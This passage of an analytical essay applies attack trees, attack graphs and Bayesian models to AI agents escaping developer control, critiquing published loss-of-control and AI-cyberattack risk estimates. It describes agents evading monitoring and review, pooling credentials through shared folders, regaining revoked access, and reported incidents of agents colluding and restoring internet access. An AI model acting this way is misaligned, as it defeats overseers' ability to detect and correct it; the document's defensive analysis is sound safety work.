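The error is small in that case, but it can be large. Suppose that monitoring and human review depend on the same logs, and that both miss the agent whenever the logs are incomplete, which has a probability of 0.2. The same leaf then satisfies both branches of the AND node at O, so the probability of O is 0.2. The simple method multiplies the two branches and gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which would make G look five times less likely than it is.

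The simple method can overestimate the cost of an attack. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) describes an intruder who has to get past a turnstile and then through an office door. At the turnstile, the intruder can distract the guard for $30 or use a forged badge for $100. At the door, the intruder can use a forged badge, again for $100, or follow an employee in for $80. Working up the tree gives $30 + $80 = $110. But one forged badge works in both places, so the cheapest attack costs $100.

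Both answers can be right, so the analyst has to decide which meaning is intended. The answer is $110 if the intruder needs a new badge for each barrier. Mauw and Oostdijk interpret trees this way, letting a leaf occur more than once in an attack. A fact such as "the logs are incomplete" can sensibly be counted only once, because the logs cannot become incomplete a second time.

Some measures avoid the problem, including the least skill an attacker needs, because an attacker with enough skill for a step still has enough the second time. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that working from the bottom up remains correct with shared leaves if counting a value twice changes nothing and adding unnecessary steps never improves the result.

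### Binary decision diagrams

For other measures, the usual fix is a binary decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no questions about the leaves, arranged so that each leaf appears at most once on any path.

A slightly more realistic version of the logging example shows how it works. Monitoring misses the agent if the logs are incomplete (probability 0.10) or if the agent's work looks ordinary to the software (0.10). Human review misses it if the logs are incomplete or if the reviewer is in a hurry (0.40). These numbers are invented too. The diagram for O is:

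1. Are the logs incomplete? If so, both checks miss the agent and the result is 1. Otherwise, go to question 2.
2. Does the work look ordinary to the software? If not, monitoring catches the agent and the result is 0. Otherwise, go to question 3.
3. Is the reviewer in a hurry? If so, the result is 1. Otherwise, it is 0.

The analyst then calculates backwards from the last question. The value of each question is *p* × (the value after "yes") + (1 − *p*) × (the value after "no"), where *p* is the probability of "yes":

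- Question 3: 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.40
- Question 2: 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.04
- Question 1: 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.136

Working up the original tree would have given 0.19 for monitoring and 0.46 for review, and so 0.19 × 0.46 = 0.087 for O. The correct value is more than 50% higher. The analyst can also use the same diagram to find the least cost, by taking the smaller of two values at each question, either the value after "no" or the value after "yes" plus the cost of the leaf.

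On a tree without shared leaves, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes and connections. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding the smallest successful attack on a tree with shared leaves is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every such tree. *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) proves that calculating the exact probability of the root is also NP-hard when leaves are shared. In the worst case, a decision diagram grows exponentially with the number of leaves. Most are far smaller in practice, but their size depends on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is NP-hard too.

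Often only part of a tree has shared leaves. In the logging example, all the shared leaves are inside O, so the analyst can solve O with a decision diagram, replace it with a single leaf of 0.136 and work up the rest of the tree as before, which gives a G of about 0.0050. Fault-tree engineers call a self-contained part like this a module. *Fixed-Parameter Tractable Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs, via String Diagram Algebraisation* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2026) shows that measures such as least cost can be computed in polynomial time on diagrams that are nearly trees, but it does not test how much this helps in practice.

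Computing time is unlikely to be a problem for trees about AI agents. A tree with 20 leaves has about a million combinations, which an ordinary computer can check one by one. The greater danger is that an analyst fails to notice that two leaves with different names, such as "monitoring misses it" and "review misses it", depend on the same fact.

### Steps that take time

The order of the steps matters when the analyst estimates how quickly an attack could succeed. An AND node takes as long as its slowest branch if the steps can happen at the same time, but the times add up if the steps have to happen in order. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) formally defined a node for ordered steps, usually written SAND.

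R2 should be a SAND node, because access has to come before setting up. Suppose that on the outside route gaining access takes 10 days and setting up takes 4, while on the inside route arranging to run secretly on the developer's machines takes 12. With a plain AND node, the outside route takes 10 days and appears faster. With a SAND node it takes 14, so the inside route is faster, and the developer has 12 days to notice something instead of 10.

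Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues handle ordered steps by adding a third rule to those for AND and OR. The calculation then works from the bottom up if no leaves are shared. They left trees with both ordered steps and shared leaves as an open problem for measures in general. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2021) solved it for the shortest attack time in *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming*, by turning the tree into linear constraints and using standard optimisation software to find the minimum. On large artificial trees, this method and the division into modules each saved considerable computing time.

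### Ranges instead of single numbers

Analysts seldom know a leaf's value exactly. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) calls this a key bottleneck in calculating with attack trees. Giving each leaf a range is more honest. For G, the ranges might be 0.02 to 0.30 for M, 0.10 to 0.50 for R1, 0.20 to 0.60 for r2a, 0.10 to 0.50 for r2b, 0.10 to 0.40 for O1 and 0.30 to 0.70 for O2.

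The simplest method is to calculate the tree twice, once with all the low values and once with all the high ones. Here G is between 0.00007 and 0.055, and the high value is nearly 800 times the low one. This works because raising the probability of a leaf never lowers the probability of the root. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) uses the same property in a fast method for fuzzy numbers, which describe how plausible each value in a range is. The property fails if the tree includes defences, since a more reliable defence makes the root less likely. For the upper bound, the analyst then has to combine the high values for the attacker's steps with the low values for the defences.

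Such a wide range is of little use, and its ends are improbable unless the analyst has misjudged every leaf in the same direction. A Monte Carlo calculation estimates how likely the values within it are. A computer draws a random value for each leaf from its range, calculates the root, and repeats this thousands of times. If every value within a leaf's range is equally likely and the draws are independent, the average for G is 0.0077, and about nine in ten results lie between 0.001 and 0.02, which is still about a twentyfold spread. The spread would be wider if one overconfident analyst had chosen all six ranges, because the errors would tend to go the same way.

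When leaf values come from repeated tests, the number of tests limits their precision. *QuADTool* (2024), a program for attack–defence trees, gives each leaf a margin of error and the probability that the true value lies outside it, then uses these to calculate the same two values for the root.

### Which leaf moves the root most

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the root's probability changes when a leaf's probability does. One measure is the swing, which is the root's probability if the leaf is certain minus its probability if the leaf is impossible. Fault-tree engineers call this Birnbaum importance. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021) recommends it because it needs much less computing than drawing many random values for each leaf. Another measure, related to what fault-tree engineers call risk reduction worth,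 is how much the root's probability falls if the defender blocks the leaf completely.

The last column of this table varies one leaf at a time over its range and keeps the others at their original values:

| Leaf | Swing | G if blocked | G over the leaf's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.0370 | 0 | 0.0007–0.0111 |
| O1 | 0.0185 | 0 | 0.0019–0.0074 |
| R1 | 0.0090 | 0.0010 | 0.0019–0.0055 |
| O2 | 0.0074 | 0 | 0.0022–0.0052 |
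| r2b | 0.0028 | 0.0030 | 0.0033–0.0044 |
| r2a | 0.0018 | 0.0030 | 0.0034–0.0041 |

The columns rank R1 and O2 differently. R1 has the larger swing, so lowering its probability by one percentage point reduces G by more than doing the same to O2. But O2 is part of both routes, so halving its probability halves G. Halving R1 reduces G by only about a third, because outside computing remains available. The fairer comparison depends on what a safeguard achieves for its price. A training course that halves the number of agents that reviewers miss, for example, should be judged by the effect of halving.

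A leaf's swing does not depend on its own value. M ranks first largely because its value is low, so making it certain would multiply G by ten. O1 has a larger swing than O2 for a similar reason. Review is the weaker of the two checks, so G depends more on monitoring, and the swing of O1 would shrink if reviewers improved.

Varying M over its range also changes G the most, by a factor of 15, so better evidence about the agent's motives would narrow the estimate most. M is not necessarily the best place for a safeguard, because a developer may know how to improve its monitoring but have no reliable way to change what its agents pursue.

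Analysts can also test whether errors in the inputs would change a ranking. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) tested a method that predicts which target an intruder will choose. It randomly varied the assumed value of every possible target, 200 times at each level of error, and counted how often the top target stayed the same. The ranking was sensitive to these errors.

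In the tree for G, the inside route is better whenever R1 is more likely than R2. With the ranges above, this is true in about 91% of random draws, even though the probability of G varies about twentyfold. So the ranking of the two routes is much more reliable than the probability at the root. A developer could act on the ranking by securing its own machines first, even if it does not know whether the risk is nearer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50.

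## Attack graphs and the build-up of access

In the tree for G, "it uses the developer's machines" is a single leaf, R1. An agent might reach it gradually, using each new piece of access to gain another. An attack graph describes this better than a tree because routes in a graph can loop as well as rejoin.

*Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs*, by Wang, Singhal and Jajodia, gives a small example with three machines. An attacker on machine 0 wants full control of machine 2 and first needs an ordinary user's access to it. The attacker can gain this access directly or through machine 1, which the attacker can enter in two ways. A tree could show these three routes, but it could not show the two ways back from machine 2 into machine 1, because a branch of a tree cannot lead back to where it came from.

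Wang and colleagues leave the links that lead back out of their calculation, because an attacker who starts on machine 0 gains nothing by following them. An attacker who starts on machine 2 and wants to reach machine 1 would use only those links. A graph can therefore cover several starting points and goals, whereas a tree has one root. An early tool by Phillips and Swiler, described in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, covered attacks from both outside and inside a network, which is useful for AI agents because they start inside.

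### Facts and steps

Analysts used to draw attack graphs by hand. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing reproduce one from Sandia National Laboratories and describe such graphs as filling a whiteboard from floor to ceiling. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) explain in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* how the program MulVAL generates attack graphs automatically.

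MulVAL starts with general rules and facts about the system, such as which machines can connect to each other and which programs have known flaws. Each rule adds a new fact when all its preconditions hold. For example, if a program has a flaw that lets outsiders take control, and the attacker can connect to it, then the attacker can run commands on the machine it runs on. MulVAL applies the rules until no new facts appear and records which facts led to which in an attack graph. Each use of a rule works like an AND node, because it needs all its preconditions, and each fact works like an OR node, because any one use of a rule that produces it is enough.

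MulVAL was the first system to automate the whole process, taking its facts from network scanners and public databases of software flaws, according to *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols* (Stan, Bitton and colleagues, 2019). People still have to write the rules, although *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) studies rules that AI generates from descriptions in ordinary language.

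Many companies already use a related kind of graph, in which the nodes are accounts, groups and computers and the links are permissions. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes analysing these graphs as standard practice in enterprise security. A developer could add its AI agents to such a graph as accounts.

### Two agents that pool their access

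Suppose that a developer runs two agents. Agent A searches the company's code, and agent B maintains one of its machines. Neither should be able to use the cluster, a group of machines for large computing jobs. Four facts hold at the start:

- **F1:** A's account can use the code-search tool.
- **F2:** The code contains a key to the cluster, which an employee left there by mistake.
- **F3:** A and B can both use a shared folder.
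- **F4:** B's machine has a connection to the cluster, but A's does not.

Three steps follow from them:

| Step | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1 and F2 | F5: A has the key |
| 2 | F3 and F5 | F6: B has the key |
| 3 | F4 and F6 | F7: B can start jobs on the cluster |

Alone, A can obtain the key but cannot connect to the cluster, and B can connect but has no key. A developer that checked each agent separately would find that neither could reach F7, even though together they can reach it in three steps.

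Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither could reach alone whenever a step has more than one precondition. The proof needs only three capabilities, two harmless ones and a forbidden one that requires both. If every step had a single precondition, two agents together could reach only what one or the other could reach alone. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper adds evidence that they are common in agents' ordinary work. In 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that depended on several capabilities. These tasks were not attacks, but they suggest that a graph that gives each step only one precondition would miss a lot.

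Spera's proof combines the two agents' capabilities, so it assumes that the agents can share them. In the example, they can share them only because of F3. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, makes this condition explicit. One agent can influence another if it can write to something that the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as two-way even when it looks one-way, because an agent that only receives tasks can still influence the sender through its answers. An agent with no access of its own can also matter if it has the authority to approve access for others.

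Step 2 is easy to overlook because no permission changes. The key is just text, and A writes it in a folder it is allowed to use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends using two graphs, one showing who gives authority to whom and the other showing where information comes from and where it can go. The folder would appear only in the information graph, so a review of authority alone would miss the route.

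Pooling also weakens the common rule that one party must approve what another does. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that having one AI agent review another's actions offers less protection than having one person review another's. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents sharing an unauthorised message board in July 2026 reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

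Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) extended MulVAL to groups of AI agents in *ATAG*. They added facts for the tools each agent can use, the messages it can send, the storage it shares and its contact with the internet, then generated graphs for a trip planner and an automatic email responder. In these graphs, an outside attacker targets the agents. To study loss of control, an analyst would make an agent the attacker and start from the access it already has.

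### State graphs and logic-based graphs

One of the two main ways to build an attack graph is as a state graph, in which each node describes the whole situation at one moment, including what the attacker has and how the system is set up. Sheyner and Wing generate these graphs with a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever break a stated rule, such as "the intruder never controls the database machine". An ordinary model checker stops at the first violation, but theirs finds them all. The graph is complete only for the actions the analyst has described.

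State graphs grow very quickly. If an attacker can take ten independent steps in any order, there are 1,024 possible situations, one for each combination of completed steps, and more than 3.6 million possible orders. A logic-based graph like MulVAL's has one node for each fact, so it needs only ten nodes for the effects of those steps. Ou and colleagues write that a state graph shows how an attack can happen, while a logic-based graph shows why it can happen.

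The reduction is large in practice. In one test of the state-based approach, analysing a network of 5 machines took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 links. In *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002), Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik calculated that their method would need at most 229 nodes for the same problem. When Ou and colleagues tried a state-based tool on 10 machines with 5 flaws each, the graph had 10 million links. Their own tool handled 1,000 fully connected machines on an ordinary computer of the time.

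This relies on an assumption called monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses access once gained. The program then only has to work out whether each fact can ever become true. If access could be lost, the order of events would also matter, because an attacker might lose a key before needing it.

Ammann and colleagues admit that some attacks break the assumption, such as one that occupies a connection on an intermediate machine so that another attack cannot use it. They argue that a clever attacker could switch between the two, so the assumption reduces accuracy only a little. After more than a year of describing attacks for a model checker, their laboratory had found none for which the assumption was less plausible than this. But the attacks came from training sessions for people who test security by breaking in, and the paper does not cover what happens if somebody catches the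 attacker.

### Questions a graph can answer

An analyst can ask which facts an agent could eventually reach, by which routes, and what the developer would have to change to stop it. In the example, changing any one of F1 to F4 blocks the attack. Removing the key from the code is probably the best choice because nobody's work depends on it being there. If the agents could also send each other messages, the developer would have to close both the folder and the message channel to keep them from sharing the key.

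*Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs* automates this choice.

The method in that paper takes a cost for each change to the starting facts and finds the cheapest combination that guarantees a chosen resource stays safe. Sheyner and Wing instead look for the smallest set of attacker actions to block. That problem is NP-complete, so they approximate the answer.

A graph can also give an overall measure of difficulty. Wang and colleagues assign an effort to each step in their three-machine example, so the three routes take efforts of 13, 16 and 23. They combine alternative routes like electrical resistors in parallel, which gives an overall effort of about 11.9. This is lower than the 13 needed for the easiest route because extra routes make a network less secure. No attacker could reach the goal with an effort of 11.9, so the number is useful only for comparing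 one network with another.

### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian attack graph adds probabilities. Each node has a table that gives its probability depending on which of its parents, the facts that lead directly to it, hold. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) fills in these tables by applying the usual probability rules for AND and OR nodes to the steps' chances of success. A node that needs all its parents has a probability of zero unless they all hold. For a node that needs only one, the OR rule combines the chances of success only for steps from parents that hold.

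Suppose that a third agent, C, might also find the key to the cluster. If A has the key, the chance that it passes the key to B is 0.5, and if C has it, the chance is 0.2. These numbers are invented. The table for "B has the key" is then:

| A has the key | C has the key | Probability that B has the key |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6 |

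If A has the key with probability 0.40 and C has it with probability 0.30, independently of each other, the probability that B has it is about 0.25. The calculation also works backwards. If the developer discovers that B has the key, the probability that A had it rises from 0.40 to 0.85 and the probability that C had it rises from 0.30 to 0.44, so the developer should investigate A first.

Muñoz-González and colleagues would not include the attacker's motive in such a graph. They set the probability of the starting node to 1, meaning that the attacker is present. If it were lower, evidence of one break-in would raise the probability of every other node, even on unrelated routes, which they consider misleading. For AI agents, such a rise can be reasonable. If A and C are copies of the same model and A deliberately took a key it should not have used, C is more likely to do the same. The leaf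 M from the tree for G could therefore be a shared parent of all the agents' steps.

Their model also assumes that success in one place does not make success elsewhere more likely. Zhang, Ou and colleagues, in *An empirical study of a vulnerability metric aggregation method*, point out that an attacker who has exploited a flaw once will find it much easier to exploit again. If each attempt on its own has a 0.6 chance of success, the chance that two in a row succeed is nearly 0.6, rather than the 0.36 it would be if the attempts were independent. The same could apply to agents that tell each other what worked.

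Another difficulty is that attack graphs can contain loops but the standard Bayesian version cannot, as *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) explains. According to *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016), the no-loss assumption removes many loops but not all, so the analyst has to deal with the rest before calculating. Size is less of a problem. A full table of every combination of states for 40 nodes would take 8,192 gigabytes of memory, but Muñoz-González and colleagues handled graphs with hundreds of nodes by using a method that doesn't need such a table.

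### When a defender takes access away

A developer can revoke an agent's credentials, the passwords and keys that prove what it may do. Suppose the cluster's key changes every night. A finds the key on Monday and leaves it in the folder, but B does not read it until Tuesday. By then the key no longer works, so step 3 fails. A logic-based graph still shows that B can reach the cluster, because in the graph "B has the key" stays true permanently.

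This error is on the cautious side. If an agent cannot reach a goal even when it never loses anything it has gained, it also cannot do so when it loses some of those things, provided that the graph includes every relevant fact and rule. But the graph is the same whether the key changes every hour or never, so it cannot show whether faster revocation would be worth the money. The root of the tree for G requires agents to keep running for 30 days, which gives a developer plenty of time to revoke something.

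Revocation may also fail. If B has already started a job on the cluster, changing the key may not stop it. And if the cluster stores a copy of each new key where B's job can read it, F7 leads back to F6 and B can recover what it lost. This loop is redundant under the no-loss assumption, since B already has the key, but it lets B keep its access if that assumption is dropped. Agents may also find a different way back. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents did so in July 2026, regaining internet access after OpenAI had revoked their credentials.

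The assumption also rules out steps that depend on something being absent, which is a problem for the branch of the tree called "nobody finds and stops it". An agent starts out unnoticed and can lose that advantage at any step. State graphs can represent this loss. Sheyner and Wing label each action as detectable, stealthy or available in both forms, and a detectable action raises an alarm. But their defender only watches, and they acknowledge leaving out an administrator's efforts to hinder an attack or repair the damage.

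A practical compromise would be to use a logic-based graph of the whole company to find the routes that matter, then build a state graph of only the facts on those routes, including the developer's power to revoke keys and stop jobs. The agents in the example can change only three facts, so the state graph would be tiny.

### What the method needs and leaves out

An attack graph needs a current inventory of what each agent may do, where the credentials are, which machines can connect, what the agents share and which weaknesses exist. If nobody knows that the key is in the code, F2 is missing and the graph shows no attack. The inventory is hard to keep up to date because, as *AI Security Priorities* notes, companies designed their access management systems for people with stable roles, while agents may exist only briefly.

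Information about weaknesses is also incomplete. Gandhi and colleagues found no standard database of flaws in language models like those for ordinary software, so they started their own. The rules have gaps too. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) collected the rules that researchers had written for MulVAL and found they covered less than a quarter of the techniques in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The survey concluded that MulVAL was not yet a reliable tool for assessing risk.

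Muñoz-González and colleagues exclude unknown weaknesses, attacks that deceive people, and insider attacks, and describe such assumptions as common in attack graph research. These exclusions matter more than usual for AI agents. The agent is an insider, although an analyst can allow for this by including its permissions among the starting facts. Persuasion is harder to include. A rule could state that an employee gives B the key if B asks convincingly, but no scanner can detect which employees would agree.

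An inventory cannot include unknown weaknesses. An analyst can still test how much the system depends on their absence by adding a hypothetical flaw to each machine or tool in turn and regenerating the graph. If one such flaw would let an agent reach the cluster, the developer needs another barrier there, even without evidence that the flaw exists.

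## Where the probabilities come from

An analyst can replace the invented leaf values in the tree for G by counting past incidents, testing agents under controlled conditions, asking experts, or making an assumption and labelling it as one. Most published models combine these sources, and once the numbers are in a tree, it is hard to tell a measurement from a guess.

### Counts, tests, judgement and assumption

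Past incidents give a probability only if the analyst also knows how many attempts failed, which hardly anyone knows for computer crime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, point out that attackers reveal little about their failures and that victims can report only the attacks they notice. Total losses are also uncertain. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide. The figures differ in scope, and the larger one has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

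Tests give a frequency under known conditions. A developer could test r2b, "it sets itself up there", by giving an agent 50 attempts in a sealed copy of an outside computing service. The developer could test O1 and O2 by having staff plant disguised work and counting how often the software and the reviewers miss it. Someone still has to judge how well the results apply to the real world. Neither test measures leaf M, how likely the agent is to try.

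Expert judgement usually fills these gaps. An assumption can fill them too, if the analyst varies it and shows what changes.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues made one of the first systematic attempts to turn AI test results into estimates of harm. Most of the work took place at SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk. The team chose nine scenarios, from hobbyists' phishing emails to espionage by states, and divided the risk in each into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does. They first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then picked tests as indicators of AI capability, asked experts how each factor would change as AI solved harder tasks, and combined the answers into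 a range for yearly damage.

Murray and colleagues considered attack trees but decided against them because a tree for one network would not represent thousands of others, data on particular networks are scarce, and the experts would have had to estimate too many values. Instead, the team divided each attack into at most 14 tactics from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumed that every tactic in the model has to succeed. In effect, this is an attack tree with one large AND node. They divided some tactics further using AND gates, OR gates, which give the chance that at least one route works, and CHOICE gates, which give the chance that the chosen route works when an attacker can try only one.

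The indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programs that reward people for finding them. The hardest task an AI can solve represents its overall capability. Some of the scenarios depend on the ability to deceive people, which neither benchmark tests, so the experts had to extrapolate.

SaferAI collected the estimates using a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). For each question, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and answer again privately. This takes a lot of time. The scenario of ransomware attacks on smaller companies had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates. Nine of the 43 experts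 SaferAI approached took part, and they estimated only this scenario.

The experts' answers were uneven. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same estimate at every level of difficulty. The correlation between an expert's disagreement with the group and the width of their ranges varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, although experts who disagreed might be expected to give wider ranges.

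For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts by giving the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds and asking for estimates from each. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increase in total risk was in some cases less than a tenth as large. The simulated experts also sometimes expected a more capable AI to cause less harm. Nobody knows the true values, so the comparison shows only how closely the model's estimates match those of nine people.

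The last step is a Monte Carlo calculation in which each run takes all its values from one expert. This keeps errors in the same direction, such as one expert's consistent pessimism, from averaging out.

The calculation can still mislead. SaferAI calculates the mean of an uncertain quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. For example, if the baseline number of attackers is between 1,000 and 9,000, most likely 2,000, the mean is 3,000. If a simulated expert then estimates that the number with AI is between 1,500 and 2,900, most likely 2,200, the most likely value rises by 10% but the mean falls to 2,200. According to SaferAI, this effect helps explain why espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies appear less dangerous with the AI of 2025 than without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

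### One pathway, two probabilities

Anterola and colleagues borrowed SaferAI's values for ransomware attacks on smaller companies to estimate a related attack, in which an intruder takes over a company's whole network. The attacker has to find a target, get in, run software there, gain wider permissions, reach other machines, gather data, get the data out and cause damage. The chance of success is

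1.00 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084.

They also had a second estimate, from a test that runs the attack from beginning to end. The UK's AI Security Institute and others have let AI agents loose on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues collected these results:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
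|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Six successes in ten give an estimated probability of 0.60, about seven times the product of the phase probabilities. Anterola and colleagues regard the two numbers as estimates of the same quantity and leave the difference as an open question.

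Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Six successes in ten attempts give an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.88, well above 0.084. But an earlier evaluation of the same model recorded only three successes in ten, and the interval for that result, 0.07 to 0.65, just includes 0.084.

The phase probabilities borrowed from SaferAI do not quite fit the test, because they describe ransomware, whereas the hardest parts of the simulated attack are reaching other machines and getting data out. Anterola and colleagues varied the probabilities for those two phases over plausible ranges, but the product only moved between 0.05 and 0.12. The simulated network also has a fixed way in, but even if getting in were certain, the product would rise only to 0.14.

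The two numbers may also describe different attackers. The phase values seem to belong to SaferAI's baseline, which assumes that attackers get no useful help from AI. If so, AI could account for much of the gap. The models in the table went from completing no attacks to completing six in ten within two months, so any value for this pathway needs a date and a model name.

Retries could matter just as much. If an attacker has one independent second try at every phase, the chance of getting in rises from 0.60 to 0.84, and similar improvements in the other phases bring the product to 0.47. With three tries at each phase, the product is 0.75. An agent working through the 32 steps can recover from many mistakes, and agents did better when they had more computing power for the attempt. SaferAI asked its experts for the overall chance of succeeding at each tactic, however often the attacker uses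 it, so careful experts may already have allowed for retries. In a real company, a failed try might also alert somebody.

Anterola and colleagues used 0.60, and estimate that AI adds $12 billion a year in damage through this pathway. With 0.084, the same formula gives about $1.7 billion. For the damage without AI, they assumed a 0.50 chance that such an attack succeeds, which they chose so that the damage from ten pathways would add up to $500 billion. None of these three values is a measured rate for attacks on real companies.

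### Two models of loss of control

A study posted in June 2026 applied similar methods to loss of control itself. It used a bow-tie diagram, in which a fault tree on the left leads to one central event and an event tree on the right shows what could follow. The central event was human loss of control over advanced AI by 2070. The left side had six threats, such as deceptive AI and attempts to seize resources, each with two or three barriers. For example, deceptive AI had a 20% chance of arising, and its three barriers had a 60%, 50% and 45% chance of failing, so this path contributed 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%. The study drew its inputs from ranges 1,000 times and estimated a 12.8% chance of losing control, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

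That interval is far too narrow for such uncertain inputs. The authors drew every value independently, so high and low draws mostly cancelled out. The same formula gives 4% with every input at the low end of its range and 30% with every input at the high end. "Scalable alignment techniques", meaning ways to keep increasingly capable AI on task, appear as a barrier against three of the threats. If these techniques are worse than expected, all three paths become more likely together, a correlation that independent draws leave out.

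The input probabilities come from experts indirectly, through books, papers and surveys. Often no source gave the number needed, so it had to be inferred. The 18% chance of power-seeking AI, for example, was derived partly from a survey in which the median expert put the risk of human extinction at 5%. The result was then said to agree with expert estimates, but this is weak confirmation because some of those estimates came from the same sources.

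The right side of the diagram has a more basic problem. The paper reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 if control is lost, and concludes that the later safeguards usually work. But its formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so 1.85 is not the expected severity once control is lost. Without that factor, the central values add up to about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds six overlapping consequences. The paper therefore does not support the idea that losing control would usually be mild.

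After the intrusion at Hugging Face, Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) modelled a narrower case in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, in which an agent under test harms an outside organisation. The agent must take a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escape its environment, gain usable access, keep that access long enough to act, and avoid detection. They calculated a probability for each stage from the agent's capability and the weakness of the controls. With average inputs and weak controls, the five probabilities are about 0.36, 0.53, 0.46, 0.32 and 0.75, which multiply to roughly 2%.

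All of the inputs are assumptions, as Ozer and colleagues make clear. They simulated 100,000 runs for each of four sets of controls:

| Controls | Runs ending in outside harm |
|---|---|
| Weak throughout | 2.5% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.9% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.1% |
| Strong in all four areas | 0.3% |

They warn readers not to treat these percentages as real-world rates and emphasise their order instead. To check that order, they ran the formulas 300 times, randomly changing every coefficient by up to 25%. Strong controls in all areas came out best every time, and weak controls came out worst.

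That result was almost guaranteed, because in every formula a weaker control makes the agent's success more likely, and a change of 25% cannot reverse this. The model would have ranked the four-part defence first whatever real agents were like. The order of the two middle rows is more informative, since monitoring did not obviously have to beat isolation. But monitoring affects two stages in the formulas and isolation only one. If isolation also made it harder for an agent to keep its access, which seems plausible, the gap might shrink or the order might reverse.

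When the inputs are invented, the rate is worthless, but a ranking can still hold, as with the two routes in the tree for G. The ranking is trustworthy only if it stays the same across wide ranges of inputs and other reasonable formulas, and if it could have come out differently.

### The case against numbers

Carlucci and colleagues argue that quantitative modelling works for cyberattacks but fails at every stage for loss of control. They say that loss of control has no catastrophic precedents, no established framework for breaking it into measurable steps, and no tests of propensity mature enough to supply inputs. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI, one of the paper's four authors, also worked on the cyberattack models, so the objection does not come from a general opposition to quantitative modelling.

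SaferAI intended the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) to cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its researchers have since said that they are taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

The point about steps is correct. The bow-tie study has six threats, Ozer and colleagues have five stages and the tree for G has six leaves, and the three lists have little in common. An analyst can still calculate with any one of them, but analysts using different lists can't compare results or pool data as researchers who share ATT&CK can. An agreed list would help, though it would not supply the probabilities. Even for cyberattacks, which have ATT&CK and decades of records, SaferAI found little data on how often each step succeeds.

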